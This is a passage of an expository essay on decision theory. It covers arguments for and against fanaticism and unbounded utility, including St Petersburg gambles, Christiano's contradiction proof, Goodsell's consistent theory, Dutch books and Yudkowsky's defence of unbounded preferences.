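The other is that such a chance never beats any sure benefit, however trivial. We can arrange probabilities from one in a billion up to 1 as a ladder, with the rungs as close together as we like. If some benefit on each rung were better than some benefit on the rung above, scale independence would let us combine these comparisons to show that some benefit on the bottom rung beats a sure one, which this option rules out. So there must be two neighbouring rungs where nothing on the lower one is better than anything on the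 higher one. Saving 10^(10^10) lives with one probability would then be no better than preventing a headache with a probability a trillionth higher.

Wilkinson objects that an agent with bounded utility violates scale independence. He assumes totalism, the view that the value of a world is the total value of the lives in it, and argues that this total has no natural unit. The same outcomes could have the values 1 and 2 or 1,000 and 2,000, so he concludes that totalism has no basis for treating the two pairs differently. But saving a thousand times as many people changes the world, not just the unit, so an agent can treat one life differently from a thousand and still rank gambles the same way in every unit. Wilkinson allows that a richer version of totalism could draw such a distinction, but sees no independent reason to adopt it.

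### What the agent cannot affect

Other arguments for fanaticism start from separability, the principle that what you cannot affect should make no difference to your choice. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) reconstructs one such argument from Beckstead and Thomas. In the example below, you choose between two gambles that create happy lives, More and Less. Events in a distant galaxy, which you cannot influence, depend on the same chance event as the gambles.

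| Happy lives | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.0001 | Probability 0.8999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Less | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| More and distant galaxy | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Less and distant galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

More is better than Less, since it has a far higher chance of creating far more lives. By separability, it must still be better when we include the galaxy. This means a 0.1 chance of 1,001,000 lives is better than a 0.1001 chance of 1,000 lives, which is one of the devil's trades. If a timid agent refuses that trade, its choice between More and Less depends on a galaxy it cannot affect. If it never refuses such trades, transitivity leads it to fanaticism.

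A related argument relies on the principle of stochastic dominance instead of a chain of trades. Russell proves it, and *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains it with an example about a distant planet. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. The principle says that the dominating gamble is better. Here is a small version of the argument that uses a fair die.

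| Happy lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safe and distant planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Risky and distant planet | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the planet included, Safe gives an equal chance of each total from 1 to 6. Risky gives the same chances but replaces the 6 with a 7, so it dominates. If the planet is irrelevant to the choice, Risky must also be better without it, so a 1/6 chance of saving seven lives is better than saving one for certain. By the same reasoning with a trillion-sided die, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion and one lives is also better than saving one for certain. The agent comes close to maximizing the expected number of lives saved, even though neither principle refers to expected value.

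Russell doubts that separability can support this argument. Unrestricted separability conflicts with stochastic dominance once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. A version restricted to finitely many outcomes is consistent and is all the die example requires. But the reason for believing in separability, that unaffected events are irrelevant, applies equally to the infinite cases where separability fails.

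The arguments also require that a life far away can make up for a life nearby. Suppose instead that n lives here have utility 1 − 2^(−n), m lives on the planet have utility 1 − 2^(−m), and we add the two. This agent satisfies separability and prefers Safe whatever happens on the planet, because one sure life here is worth 0.5 and Risky only about 0.17. The argument fails because equal totals are no longer equally good. Five lives there and none here have a utility of 0.97, while four there and one here have 1.44. This agent avoids fanaticism, but it has to care where people live. Russell also considers it strange that there could be a limit to how much value a galaxy can contain.

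### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

In the examples with the galaxy and the die, the distant events depend on the same chance event as the agent's own gamble. Wilkinson's main argument removes that connection. It starts with background independence, the weaker principle that fixed events the agent cannot change don't affect the ranking of its options. If you are choosing between two charities today, you shouldn't need to find out how many people flourished in ancient Egypt.

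Now suppose you are uncertain how good or bad life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that if fanaticism is false, some risky gamble is no better than a safe option, but becomes better by stochastic dominance once we add a suitable uncertain background to both. This background must give enough probability to extremely good and extremely bad pasts, but it can be independent of the gamble.

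You should then judge the risky gamble better overall. But if you learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, background independence would imply that the gamble wasn't better, whatever the facts turned out to be. So you would know in advance that research would change your mind. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

His argument requires a principle Russell calls negative reflection, which says that if one gamble wouldn't be better than another whatever the answer to some question, it isn't better before you know the answer. Russell shows that negative reflection and stochastic dominance are together inconsistent with fanaticism, so they can't both be premises in an argument for it.

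Negative reflection also conflicts with stochastic dominance in a simple case without large stakes. Suppose that neither a hike nor a show is better than the other, and that adding a free sticker to either doesn't change this. Gamble A gives you the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. Gamble B gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. A is better by stochastic dominance, because it offers the same chances plus a possible sticker. Yet whichever way the coin lands, A's prize isn't better than B's, so negative reflection implies that A isn't better. Someone who accepts that some goods are incomparable therefore has a reason to reject negative reflection, even if they have no view about fanaticism.

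Russell derives a partial result from a weaker principle, the sure-thing principle. It says that if two gambles are equally good if some event doesn't happen, their overall ranking is the same as their ranking if it does. Together with background independence, stochastic dominance and some assumptions about which outcomes the agent can compare and trade off, the principle implies fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both.

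His example utility function shows why avoiding one kind can lead to the other. It gives n happy lives a utility of −2^(−n). This rises from −1 towards 0, so a gamble that otherwise creates nobody needs a better than even chance of success to beat one happy life for certain. Adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome only rescales the utilities, so background independence holds. But the same formula has to cover unhappy lives, for which n is negative, and their utility falls without limit as their number grows. Twenty unhappy lives have a utility of about −1 million, and forty have about −1.1 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of forty unhappy lives is therefore worse than twenty for certain.

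The sure-thing principle is controversial. Buchak's theory violates it, as do theories that ignore small probabilities. One could also reject the assumption about comparisons, as Tarsney did in an earlier paper, accepting stochastic dominance as the only requirement on choices between gambles. On that view, a fanatical gamble is often neither better nor worse than the safe option, so the agent may refuse it but has no reason to think accepting it would be a mistake.

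## Gambles with infinitely many outcomes and the contradictions they produce

Someone who pays every mugger and accepts all of the devil's trades may be making a terrible mistake, but nothing so far shows that their preferences are inconsistent. If utility is unbounded, however, principles that are compatible for gambles with finitely many outcomes conflict when extended to gambles with infinitely many. An agent then has to give up one of the principles, refuse to rank some gambles, or accept a bound on utility.

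### A gamble that is better than itself

The computer scientist Paul Christiano published a short proof of such a conflict in 2022. It starts with an outcome X0 and an endless series of better outcomes, X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent prefers a 50% chance of X2, and otherwise X0, to X1 for certain, a 50% chance of X4, and otherwise X0, to X2 for certain, and so on. An agent whose utility has no upper limit has preferences like these. For example, X0 might have utility 0 and the others utilities 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

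Let G be a gamble that gives X0 with probability 1/2, X1 with probability 1/4, X2 with probability 1/8, X4 with probability 1/16 and so on. Suppose you open one box, selected by chance, from an endless row. Two ways of filling the boxes both produce G.

| Box | Probability | One filling | Its utility | Another filling | Its expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | X0 | 0 | X0 or X1, equally likely | 0.5 |
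| 2 | 1/4 | X1 | 1 | X0 or X2, equally likely | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | X2 | 3 | X0 or X4, equally likely | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | X4 | 9 | X0 or X8, equally likely | 13.5 |

When every box holds a coin toss, X0 has a total probability of 1/2, X1 has half of box 1's probability, or 1/4, and X2 has half of box 2's, or 1/8. Each outcome therefore has the same probability under both fillings, so they are the same gamble, G. But the agent prefers the coin toss in every box. By the dominance principle, a gamble that is better in every part is better overall, so G is better than itself.

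Christiano's proof rearranges only probabilities, which always add up to 1. One reader suspected him of rearranging a divergent series, which can produce any answer, but the proof never adds up utilities. It also doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, that its preferences are transitive or that it can compare every pair of gambles. Each outcome would need to be only 0.00001 percent better than the last, rather than twice as good, so the proof also covers somebody who accepts every one of the devil's trades.

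An agent could avoid the contradiction by denying dominance and treating all infinitely good gambles as equally good or incomparable. Christiano finds this unsatisfying because the agent would see no benefit in adding a dollar to every outcome of G, or in doubling the probability of every good outcome.

### Good and bad outcomes in turn

That solution fails if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Suppose the outcomes have utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, 81, … and probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, …. They contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69, 2.53, … to expected utility.

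We can pair each good outcome with the bad one after it. These pairs contribute −0.25, −0.56 and so on, so each is worse than an outcome of utility 0. We can also leave the outcome of utility 1 on its own and pair each bad outcome with the good one after it. These pairs contribute 0.375, 0.84 and so on, so each is better than an outcome of utility 0, as is the outcome left on its own. If a mixture of gambles that are all worse than some outcome must also be worse than that outcome, and the same holds for better, then this gamble is both worse and better than an outcome of utility 0.

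Treating all infinitely good gambles as alike doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the principle used here only compares a gamble with a single fixed outcome. Christiano also gives a version in which each outcome is twice as important as the last, so the contributions to expected utility are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and so on. Each consecutive pair is worth 0. Pairing the outcomes from the start therefore makes the whole gamble worth 0, but setting aside the first outcome, a 1/2 chance of utility 1, and pairing the rest makes it worth more than 0.

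Utility could be unbounded in only one direction, but Christiano doubts that many people who accept unboundedly good outcomes would deny unboundedly bad ones, or the reverse. He thinks the best option for someone who accepts both is to stop ranking probability distributions and find another way to represent uncertainty.

Another reader objected that the St Petersburg gamble causes trouble for every theory, so strange results about it are weak evidence against any particular one. The reader added that rules developed for finite gambles may need adjusting. Christiano answered that his results are contradictions, which are worse than strange results. An agent could avoid them by allowing a mixture of gambles that are each better than some outcome to be no better than that outcome, but he said he would then no longer call the numbers it maximizes utilities.

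### Whether an agent must rank every infinite mixture

Scott Garrabrant, who doesn't favour unbounded utility, replied that the trouble comes from combining it with the wrong probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require an agent to rank every finite mixture of the gambles it already ranks, but not every infinite mixture. An agent could therefore have unbounded utility and rank only gambles whose expected utility converges. Some of these gambles have infinitely many outcomes, such as one that yields utility 1.5^n with probability 2^(−n). The expected utility of any finite mixture of gambles the agent ranks also converges, so the axioms never require it to rank G.

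Nate Soares made the same objection and connected it to the leverage penalty. He suggested that long St Petersburg games might be less likely than their short descriptions imply. When he asks himself why unimaginably large universes don't determine what he does, the answer seems closer to the question of how anyone could learn that so much was at stake. It doesn't seem to be that utility reaches a limit at the scale of the visible universe.

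Christiano answered that our actual uncertainty, at least about how many happy people there will be, already has the form of a St Petersburg gamble. If so, an agent with utility linear in that number can't exclude such gambles, because it faces one whenever it acts. Soares said this shifted his view a little. Christiano said he had given up on unbounded utility for practical reasons rather than because of the proofs. When he tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress using utility linear in population, he couldn't get a coherent answer.

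Garrabrant's proposal is consistent, so Christiano's proof alone doesn't refute unbounded utility. But the proposal works only if the agent's probabilities fall fast enough, and de Blanc's theorem shows that they don't under a simplicity prior when utility is computable. A defender of unbounded utility therefore needs an independent reason to use a prior whose probabilities fall faster, and Hanson's argument only partly supplies one.

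Other readers proposed that a belief should cover only finitely many outcomes. Christiano replied that he could start listing ways the universe might be and never have to stop. He added that if each decision has finitely many outcomes but a person might face any of infinitely many decisions, then the person's parents already faced a gamble with infinitely many outcomes when they chose how to raise the child.

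The philosophers Martin Smith and Frank Hong exclude these gambles in another way, by holding that whatever an agent knows has probability 1 and that an agent always knows some limit on what its options could yield. On this view, you know that a fair coin won't land tails 100 times in a row, so the enormous prizes have probability 0. Goodsell objects that you would still know this better after seeing the third toss land heads. He also imagines throwing a dart at a board with infinitely many separate regions, each with some positive probability of being hit, and a prize for each region equal to 1 divided by that probability. Every region then contributes 1 to the expected utility. To rule this out, Smith and Hong would have to show that nobody could be offered those prizes, which Goodsell sees no reason to believe.

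### Savage's seventh axiom

Leonard Savage's axioms rule out Garrabrant's reply because they apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The seventh axiom, P7, is the one that forces utility to be bounded. It implies that if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of a second, it is at least as good as the second gamble itself. As Goodsell puts it, the value of a gamble must lie between the values of its possible outcomes.

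The St Petersburg gamble is better than each of its prizes, because even a game limited to a fixed number of tosses beats any sure payoff if that number is high enough. A slightly improved version pays 3 instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads and is otherwise identical. The sure-thing principle implies that the improved gamble is better than the original. But the original is better than every prize the improved gamble could pay, so P7 implies that it is at least as good as the improved gamble, which is a contradiction. Bounded utility avoids the contradiction because no gamble can then be better than all its outcomes.

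For someone with unbounded utility, a one-in-a-million chance of playing the St Petersburg game also has infinite expected utility, so it is better than any prize the game could give. P7 therefore also implies that this chance is at least as good as playing the game for certain.

Dropping P7 removes the bound on utility, but it also removes Savage's guarantee that expected utility describes the agent's preferences over gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The agent must also accept that anyone who takes the St Petersburg gamble is certain to be disappointed. Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that such an agent can't give the gamble any value that an outcome could have. A finite value would be too low, because a long enough finite version of the game is worth more, and an infinite value would be too high, because anyone who gave up an infinitely good outcome to play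 would be certain to regret it.

The contradictions come from an endless series of finitely good outcomes. Russell and Isaacs don't object to infinite utilities as such, and Christiano gives an example of preferences that satisfy his principles even though one outcome is infinitely good. The agent always chooses the higher probability of that outcome and considers ordinary goods only to break ties. It is completely fanatical about infinite value, but it never prefers a gamble to every one of that gamble's possible outcomes.

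### One game played from two starting points

Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to what they call the countable sure-thing principle. It applies when the possibilities are divided into a list of cases, possibly infinite, each with positive probability. If one gamble is at least as good as another in every case and better in at least one, it is better overall. Savage's sure-thing principle supports this reasoning for finitely many cases.

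Goodsell uses a variant of a puzzle that Barry Nalebuff published in 1989 to show how the endless version fails. Two gambles depend on the same series of fair coin tosses. Early is the ordinary St Petersburg gamble, in which the prize's utility doubles with each toss needed to get heads. Late is the same gamble but starts counting at toss 2. Both offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they should be equally good. But once you learn how many tosses Late took, Early has an even chance of paying twice Late's prize and otherwise pays the minimum, so its expected utility is higher than Late's, whatever the number.

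| Tosses counted by Late | Late pays | Early pays if toss 1 was heads | Early pays if toss 1 was tails | Average for Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 | 1,025 |

Whatever you learn, Early is worth 1 more than Late. The countable sure-thing principle then implies that Early is better before you learn anything, which contradicts the claim that they are equally good.

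Goodsell shows that a contradiction remains even if two assumptions are limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes: that gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good, and that any two gambles can be compared. He therefore concludes that we must choose between unbounded utility and the countable sure-thing principle.

He recommends caution about intuitions on infinite gambles. By contrast, the online essay *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* relies on Russell and Isaacs' claim that the usual arguments for the finite principles work just as well for the infinite ones. For example, if an agent should satisfy the finite sure-thing principle because other people could otherwise exploit the agent, then it should satisfy the countable version for the same reason.

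### Bets that guarantee a loss

Such an agent is easy to exploit. Suppose you hold a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble, and someone offers to tell you what it pays and then, for a fee of 100, swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg gamble. Your ticket will pay a finite amount, so once you know it, you will prefer the new gamble even after the fee. But you could have seen at the start that the swap would leave you with the same chances as before, minus 100. The same person can then reveal what your new ticket pays and repeat the offer at any finite price. If you foresee this, you have a reason to pay, say, 50 to avoid learning what your ticket is worth.

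The philosopher Vann McGee described a different trap in 1999, a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Neel Krishnaswami summarized the result in an online discussion. It requires only an unbounded utility function and infinitely many states of the world with positive probability. The blog post *Trust in Bayes* restates the argument with stakes measured in units of utility. In one version, bet 1 makes you lose 1 if a coin first lands heads on toss 1 and gain 3 if it first lands heads on toss 2. Bet 2 makes you lose 4 if the first heads is on toss 2 and gain 9 if it is on toss 3, and so on.

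| First heads on toss | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |

Bet 1 has an expected gain of 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Bet 2 has an expected gain of 1/8, bet 3 of 1/16, and so on, so every bet is worth taking and the expected gains add up to 1/2. But an agent that takes them all loses 1 no matter when heads first appears. A comment on *Trust in Bayes* explains that the combined expected value of infinitely many bets can differ from the sum of their separate expected values. This can't happen if the utilities stay within a fixed range, but these bets need ever larger stakes.

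Taking only the first ten bets is an ordinary case of hijacking. The agent loses 1 about 99.9 percent of the time, and its expected gain of just under 1/2 depends on a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning 3,069. Each additional bet makes the possible win larger and less likely. If the agent takes all the bets, no possible win remains, because the next bet's loss cancels each win.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne replied in 2004 that being vulnerable to a Dutch book doesn't show that someone is irrational if the book involves infinitely many decisions. In one of their examples, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she does better by taking it. If she reasons like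 this about every piece, she is expelled. The apple contains only a finite amount of pleasure, so a bound on utility doesn't help her.

Eve does better if she can bind herself in advance. If she commits to taking a thousand pieces and no more, she gets almost everything she wants and stays in the Garden. Similarly, an agent can commit to taking only McGee's first ten bets. There is no best number to choose, since one more bet is always better, but the agent can avoid a certain loss.

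This reply is less convincing against the exchange of tickets, which takes only one decision. You could commit to keeping your ticket whatever it pays, but once you knew the amount, you would want to break the commitment. You could also commit to swapping only if the ticket pays less than some limit. As with the apple, each increase in the limit would improve the plan, but removing the limit would make you always swap, which is worse than never swapping.

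Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter*, examine further cases in which agents can be exploited repeatedly even though their preferences have no obvious defect. They consider binding and other solutions, and conclude that if these fail, the argument that exploitable agents are irrational is invalid. An agent with unbounded utility can therefore be exploited in ways that an agent with bounded utility can't, but whether this makes it irrational is disputed.

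### Why distant lives can't always be ignored

The coin tosses used for Early and Late also show why unrestricted separability conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose utility is the total number of happy lives. Let Mirror be the gamble that creates as many happy lives as Early would have created if toss 1 had landed the other way. Early, Late and Mirror all have the same chances of creating 2, 4, 8 or more lives.

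One plan runs Early on our planet and Mirror on a distant one, and a second plan runs Late on both. Replacing Mirror with Late on the distant planet leaves our planet unchanged and gives the distant planet the same chances as before, so by separability it makes no difference overall. Replacing Early with Late on our planet makes no difference for the same reason, so the two plans should be equally good. But if Late counts n tosses, the second plan creates 2^n lives on each planet, while the first creates 2 lives on one planet and 2^(n+1) on the other. The first plan would therefore be no better than the second, even though it is certain to create two more lives.

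Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a similar conflict in 2009. They gave up the principle that two gambles are equally good if they offer the same chances of the same outcomes. Goodsell finds their approach attractive in some ways, because it lets an agent add gambles together freely, but he thinks the principle is too much to give up. If he is right, we must reject separability, at least for infinite gambles.

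Goodsell also considers a principle he calls anteriority, on which two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same chances of each level of welfare under both. He concludes that this principle conflicts with minimal assumptions about choice if there are infinitely many possible people. He thinks Derek Parfit's version of the argument about ancient Egypt can't be right as it stands, because if it worked it would also establish anteriority. This weakens some of the most natural arguments for unbounded utility, though Goodsell defends others that don't depend on the principle.

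### Goodsell's consistent theory

Goodsell drops the countable sure-thing principle and proves that the remaining principles are consistent with unbounded utility. His theory, DTU, assumes that every outcome has a finite utility and that the agent can compare any two gambles. It also requires transitivity, the ordinary sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance. Together, these principles imply that the agent maximizes expected utility when choosing among gambles with finitely many outcomes.

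Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent by constructing a ranking that satisfies them. For any cap t, a gamble's capped value is its expected utility when every utility above t is counted as t and every utility below −t as −t. This value is always finite. One gamble is at least as good as another if its capped value is at least as high for every cap beyond some point.

With a cap of 1,024, the St Petersburg gamble is worth 11. Raising every prize by 1 makes it worth about 11.998. As the cap rises, both values grow without limit, but their difference approaches 1. The ranking therefore puts the improved gamble first, whereas ordinary expected utility theory gives both the same infinite value.

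The ranking of some gambles keeps reversing as the cap rises. Take a gamble whose outcome n has probability 2^(−n) and utility 4^n if n is odd, or −4^n if n is even. With caps of 4, 16, 64 and 256, it is worth about 1.3, −0.7, 3.3 and −4.7. It never settles above or below a status quo worth 0. Goodsell ranks such gambles using an ultrafilter, a mathematical device that designates certain sets of caps as decisive. Ultrafilters of the required kind exist, but nobody can write one down, and different ones rank the gamble differently. DTU therefore requires the agent to have a preference between the gamble and the status quo but doesn't specify which.

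DTU also leaves open some comparisons that expected utility theory settles. A gamble that yields n with probability 2^(−n) has an expected utility of 2, but its capped value is always a little below 2, so the constructed ranking puts it below a guaranteed 2. Another ranking that satisfies DTU treats the two as equal. Goodsell argues that we should be suspicious of expected utility theory for infinite gambles even when the sum converges, because its natural justification adds up infinitely many contributions at once, much as the countable sure-thing principle does.

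DTU makes hijacking consistent but doesn't prevent it. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal faces a gamble with only two outcomes, so under DTU he should hand over his wallet.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney defended a more permissive theory in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). It forbids an option only if another available option stochastically dominates it. For example, if 1 is added to every prize in a St Petersburg gamble, an agent must choose the improved gamble over the original. But the original doesn't dominate any certain payoff above 2, since it pays only 2 half the time.

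This changes if the agent is uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from its choice, and thinks that very good and very bad totals are likely enough. As in the example with the die and the distant planet, adding this background to both options can make a gamble dominate a certain payoff that it wouldn't dominate alone. Tarsney shows that the St Petersburg gamble then dominates every certain payoff below some limit. The limit rises as the background uncertainty is stretched over a wider range, but it is finite for any given background, so the agent may still choose a certain payoff that is large enough.

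Tarsney's theory doesn't require an agent to maximize expected utility, even for finite gambles. It limits hijacking more than DTU does, because improbable outcomes often don't determine what the agent must do. But it still permits the agent to decide based on such outcomes, for example by always preferring an option that raises the probability of an infinitely good outcome.

### Hyperreal expectations

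In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord (2025) tries to keep expected values by allowing more kinds of infinite number. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Each hyperreal can be written as an endless list of ordinary numbers. For example, the list 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. An ultrafilter determines when two lists represent the same number.

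Ord takes the value of an infinite sum to be the list of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, and this list is written ω, so 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. For a gamble, he adds up the contributions in order of utility. The St Petersburg gamble reaches a running total of 1 at utility 2, 2 at utility 4 and 3 at utility 8, so its value is the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. A half chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain, whereas with ordinary infinity both would have the same value.

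The order of addition affects the result. If we add up the same contributions toss by toss, the gamble is worth ω, which is infinitely larger than its value under Ord's order. Ord's order also causes a problem if every prize increases by 1. The prize of 8 becomes 9, so at utility 8 the original gamble's running total includes three prizes and equals 3, while the improved gamble's includes only two and equals 2.75. The improved gamble is ahead again at utility 9, but it falls slightly behind at 16, 32 and every later power of two. Whether it has the higher value therefore depends on the ultrafilter. Ord treats a claim as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter, so his formula doesn't establish that the improved gamble is better.

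He recognizes a related problem with doubling every prize and suggests adding up over probabilities instead, from the worst result to the best. He hasn't fully worked out this version.

Ord's approach gives up continuity, unless the agent can use infinitesimal probabilities, because any ordinary positive chance of an outcome worth ω is better than the St Petersburg gamble. The approach also gives up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes, though Ord's best guess is that this principle fails in infinite cases. Using more numbers isn't enough to avoid Christiano's contradictions, because those contradictions concern how an agent ranks gambles, not how it measures them.

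Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical, since it ranks even a tiny ordinary chance of an infinitely valuable outcome above every finite good. He notes that Bostrom's mugger causes similar trouble with finite stakes, so he doubts that a better treatment of infinity would solve the problem. He suggests that there may be limits to how much morality can demand, so it might be better to take the fanatical gamble but still permissible to refuse it.

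## Whether the preference is mistaken or faithfully expressed

Goodsell's theory shows that an agent can hand its wallet to a mugger without contradicting itself. The agent could still be making a mistake, but what counts as a mistake depends on what "utility function" means. The term can refer to a summary of the choices an agent would make between gambles, a measure of how good outcomes are, or a formula that somebody wrote for an agent to maximize.

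A person's preferences, her well-being, and a formula used to score her actions can all differ. According to the online essay *VNM expected utility theory*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility describes a person's decisions, not their well-being, so it makes no sense to speak of sacrificing one's own utility for others. A firefighter who knowingly dies to save two children gives up all her future well-being, but she still chooses the option with the highest expected utility by her own utility function. If her employer scores firefighters by the number of people they rescue each year, that formula may match neither her preferences nor what was good about the rescue.

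### Utility as a summary of choices

Suppose that a utility function only summarizes an agent's choices. If an outcome s has utility 10^30, a guaranteed gain has utility 100 and the status quo has utility 0, this just means that the agent would give up the gain for any chance of s above 10^(−28). The utility of s is enormous because the agent would choose such gambles, not the other way around. So nothing takes control of the agent when it gives up the gain for a 10^(−20) chance of s, and "hijacking" only describes how the choice looks to someone with different preferences.

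This defence works only for agents that would take such gambles. Suppose someone would never give up the gain, which has a utility of 100, for a one-in-a-million chance of anything. Then no outcome can have a utility above 100 million for them, because a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth more than the gain. If any utility function summarizes their choices, it is bounded, even though they may say that the value of human life has no limit.

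Perhaps no utility function represents the person's preferences. Someone might accept each of the devil's trades but refuse to exchange the first ticket for the last. An unbounded function fits their choices between neighbouring tickets and a bounded one fits the refusal, but no single function fits all of these choices.

A finite list of choices can't settle whether a utility function is bounded, either. If an agent takes a 10^(−20) chance of s over the certain gain, s must have a utility of at least 10^22, but the agent's function could be unbounded or bounded at 10^23. If the agent refuses a particular prize, that shows only that this prize wasn't good enough. To call someone's utility unbounded, we have to know what they would do at every probability, and usually our main evidence is what they say about themselves.

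### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

In his blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky replied to McGee, who had argued that utility must be bounded because an agent with unbounded utility will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Yudkowsky wrote that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He said that he loves life without limit, and that if a method of choosing makes someone with that preference lose, they should replace the method.

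Yudkowsky compared changing the preference to a bad response to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you not to take the thousand dollars in an open one. The standard theory recommends taking both boxes, so its followers usually end up with only the thousand. He wrote that changing your values to save your theory would be like deciding to prefer a thousand dollars to a million.

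McGee conceded that nobody ever places infinitely many bets. In a passage quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay in favour of bounded utility, he replied that it would be surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. *Utility need not be bounded* makes a related objection, that preferring Savage's axioms because they imply a bound is circular without a separate reason to believe in the bound. But a person can also accept the axioms for their own sake, for example because it seems absurd to prefer a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes.

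Yudkowsky said that, for any finite number N, he would not prefer an 80.0001 percent chance of living N years to an 80 percent chance of living forever plus a 0.0001 percent chance of living a googolplex years. He considered this enough to show that his utility function is unbounded.

The example shows this only if living forever is worth no more than the limit that the utility of finite lives approaches as they get longer. Suppose immediate death has utility 0 and the utility of a finite life approaches 1 as it gets longer, without reaching it. If living forever has utility 1, Yudkowsky is right that his preference conflicts with a bound. A googolplex years is then worth slightly less than 1, so an 80.0001 percent chance of N years is better once N is large enough. But if living forever has a utility of 1.00000125 or more, an 80 percent chance of it is worth at least 0.800001, which an 80.0001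 percent chance of N years can't reach for any N. A bounded utility function can therefore produce the preference he describes.

*VNM expected utility theory* offers another interpretation, in which Yudkowsky ranks immortality on a scale that takes precedence over the one for finite lifespans. Melvin Hausner worked out a theory of such preferences in 1952. In it, an agent compares its options by one expected utility and uses a second only to break ties. The agent might prefer green socks to red ones but would never give up any chance of immortality to get them. Such an agent is fanatical about living forever, but its utility for finite lives could still be bounded. The lifespan dilemma would be a better test of unbounded utility, since every life in it is finite.

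Keeping the utility function but no longer maximizing expected utility also raises a problem, because if utilities summarize choices made by that method, they lose their meaning once the agent abandons it. A critic commenting on *Trust in Bayes* told Yudkowsky that he had become a Bayesian decision theorist who didn't believe in choosing by expected utility. Yudkowsky could reply that he only needs to give up the method for infinite sets of bets, as Goodsell does, and that choices between finite gambles are enough to give utilities a meaning. Or he could say that his preferences are not up for grabs, and that the function is just a way to write them down. But he would then have to show that they fit an unbounded function, or any function at all.

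Christiano grants that unbounded utility is a claim about our preferences, so it isn't clear that anyone is free to reject it. One reader of his proof wrote that it is very easy to say "I have unbounded utility" without connecting the words to how one makes decisions. People's everyday decisions don't look like those of an agent whose expected utilities diverge, and the reader thought that anyone who discovers this conflict should ask whether they could really want what they say they want. Christiano agreed that people can be wrong about what they would prefer, since their decisions might change on reflection or their words might not match their preferences.

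Saying one has unbounded utility isn't the same as having it. But everyday behaviour is only weak evidence that someone lacks it, because a fanatical agent can look ordinary and may ignore Pascal's muggers only because it doesn't believe them. To find out what somebody prefers, we have to ask about gambles whose probabilities they accept.

### What people would refuse to risk

The economist Robert Aumann used such a gamble in 1977 to argue for a bound on utility. As Lehmann summarizes the argument in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, if utility had no upper limit, then for any chance, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should trade a long and happy life for a gamble offering that chance of the prize and immediate death otherwise. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

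If we give immediate death utility 0 and the long and happy life utility 1, we can infer the bound from the gambles a person refuses. Someone who would turn down a one-in-a-million chance regardless of the prize assigns no outcome a utility above a million. If they would consider one in a million for some prize but never one in a trillion, the bound is between a million and a trillion.

Aumann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested that the prizes in a St Petersburg game could be religious, aesthetic or emotional experiences, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain. Refusing a game with such prizes is more informative than refusing one that pays money. A person might turn down money only because they already have all they can use, but they can't claim to have enough of every possible experience.

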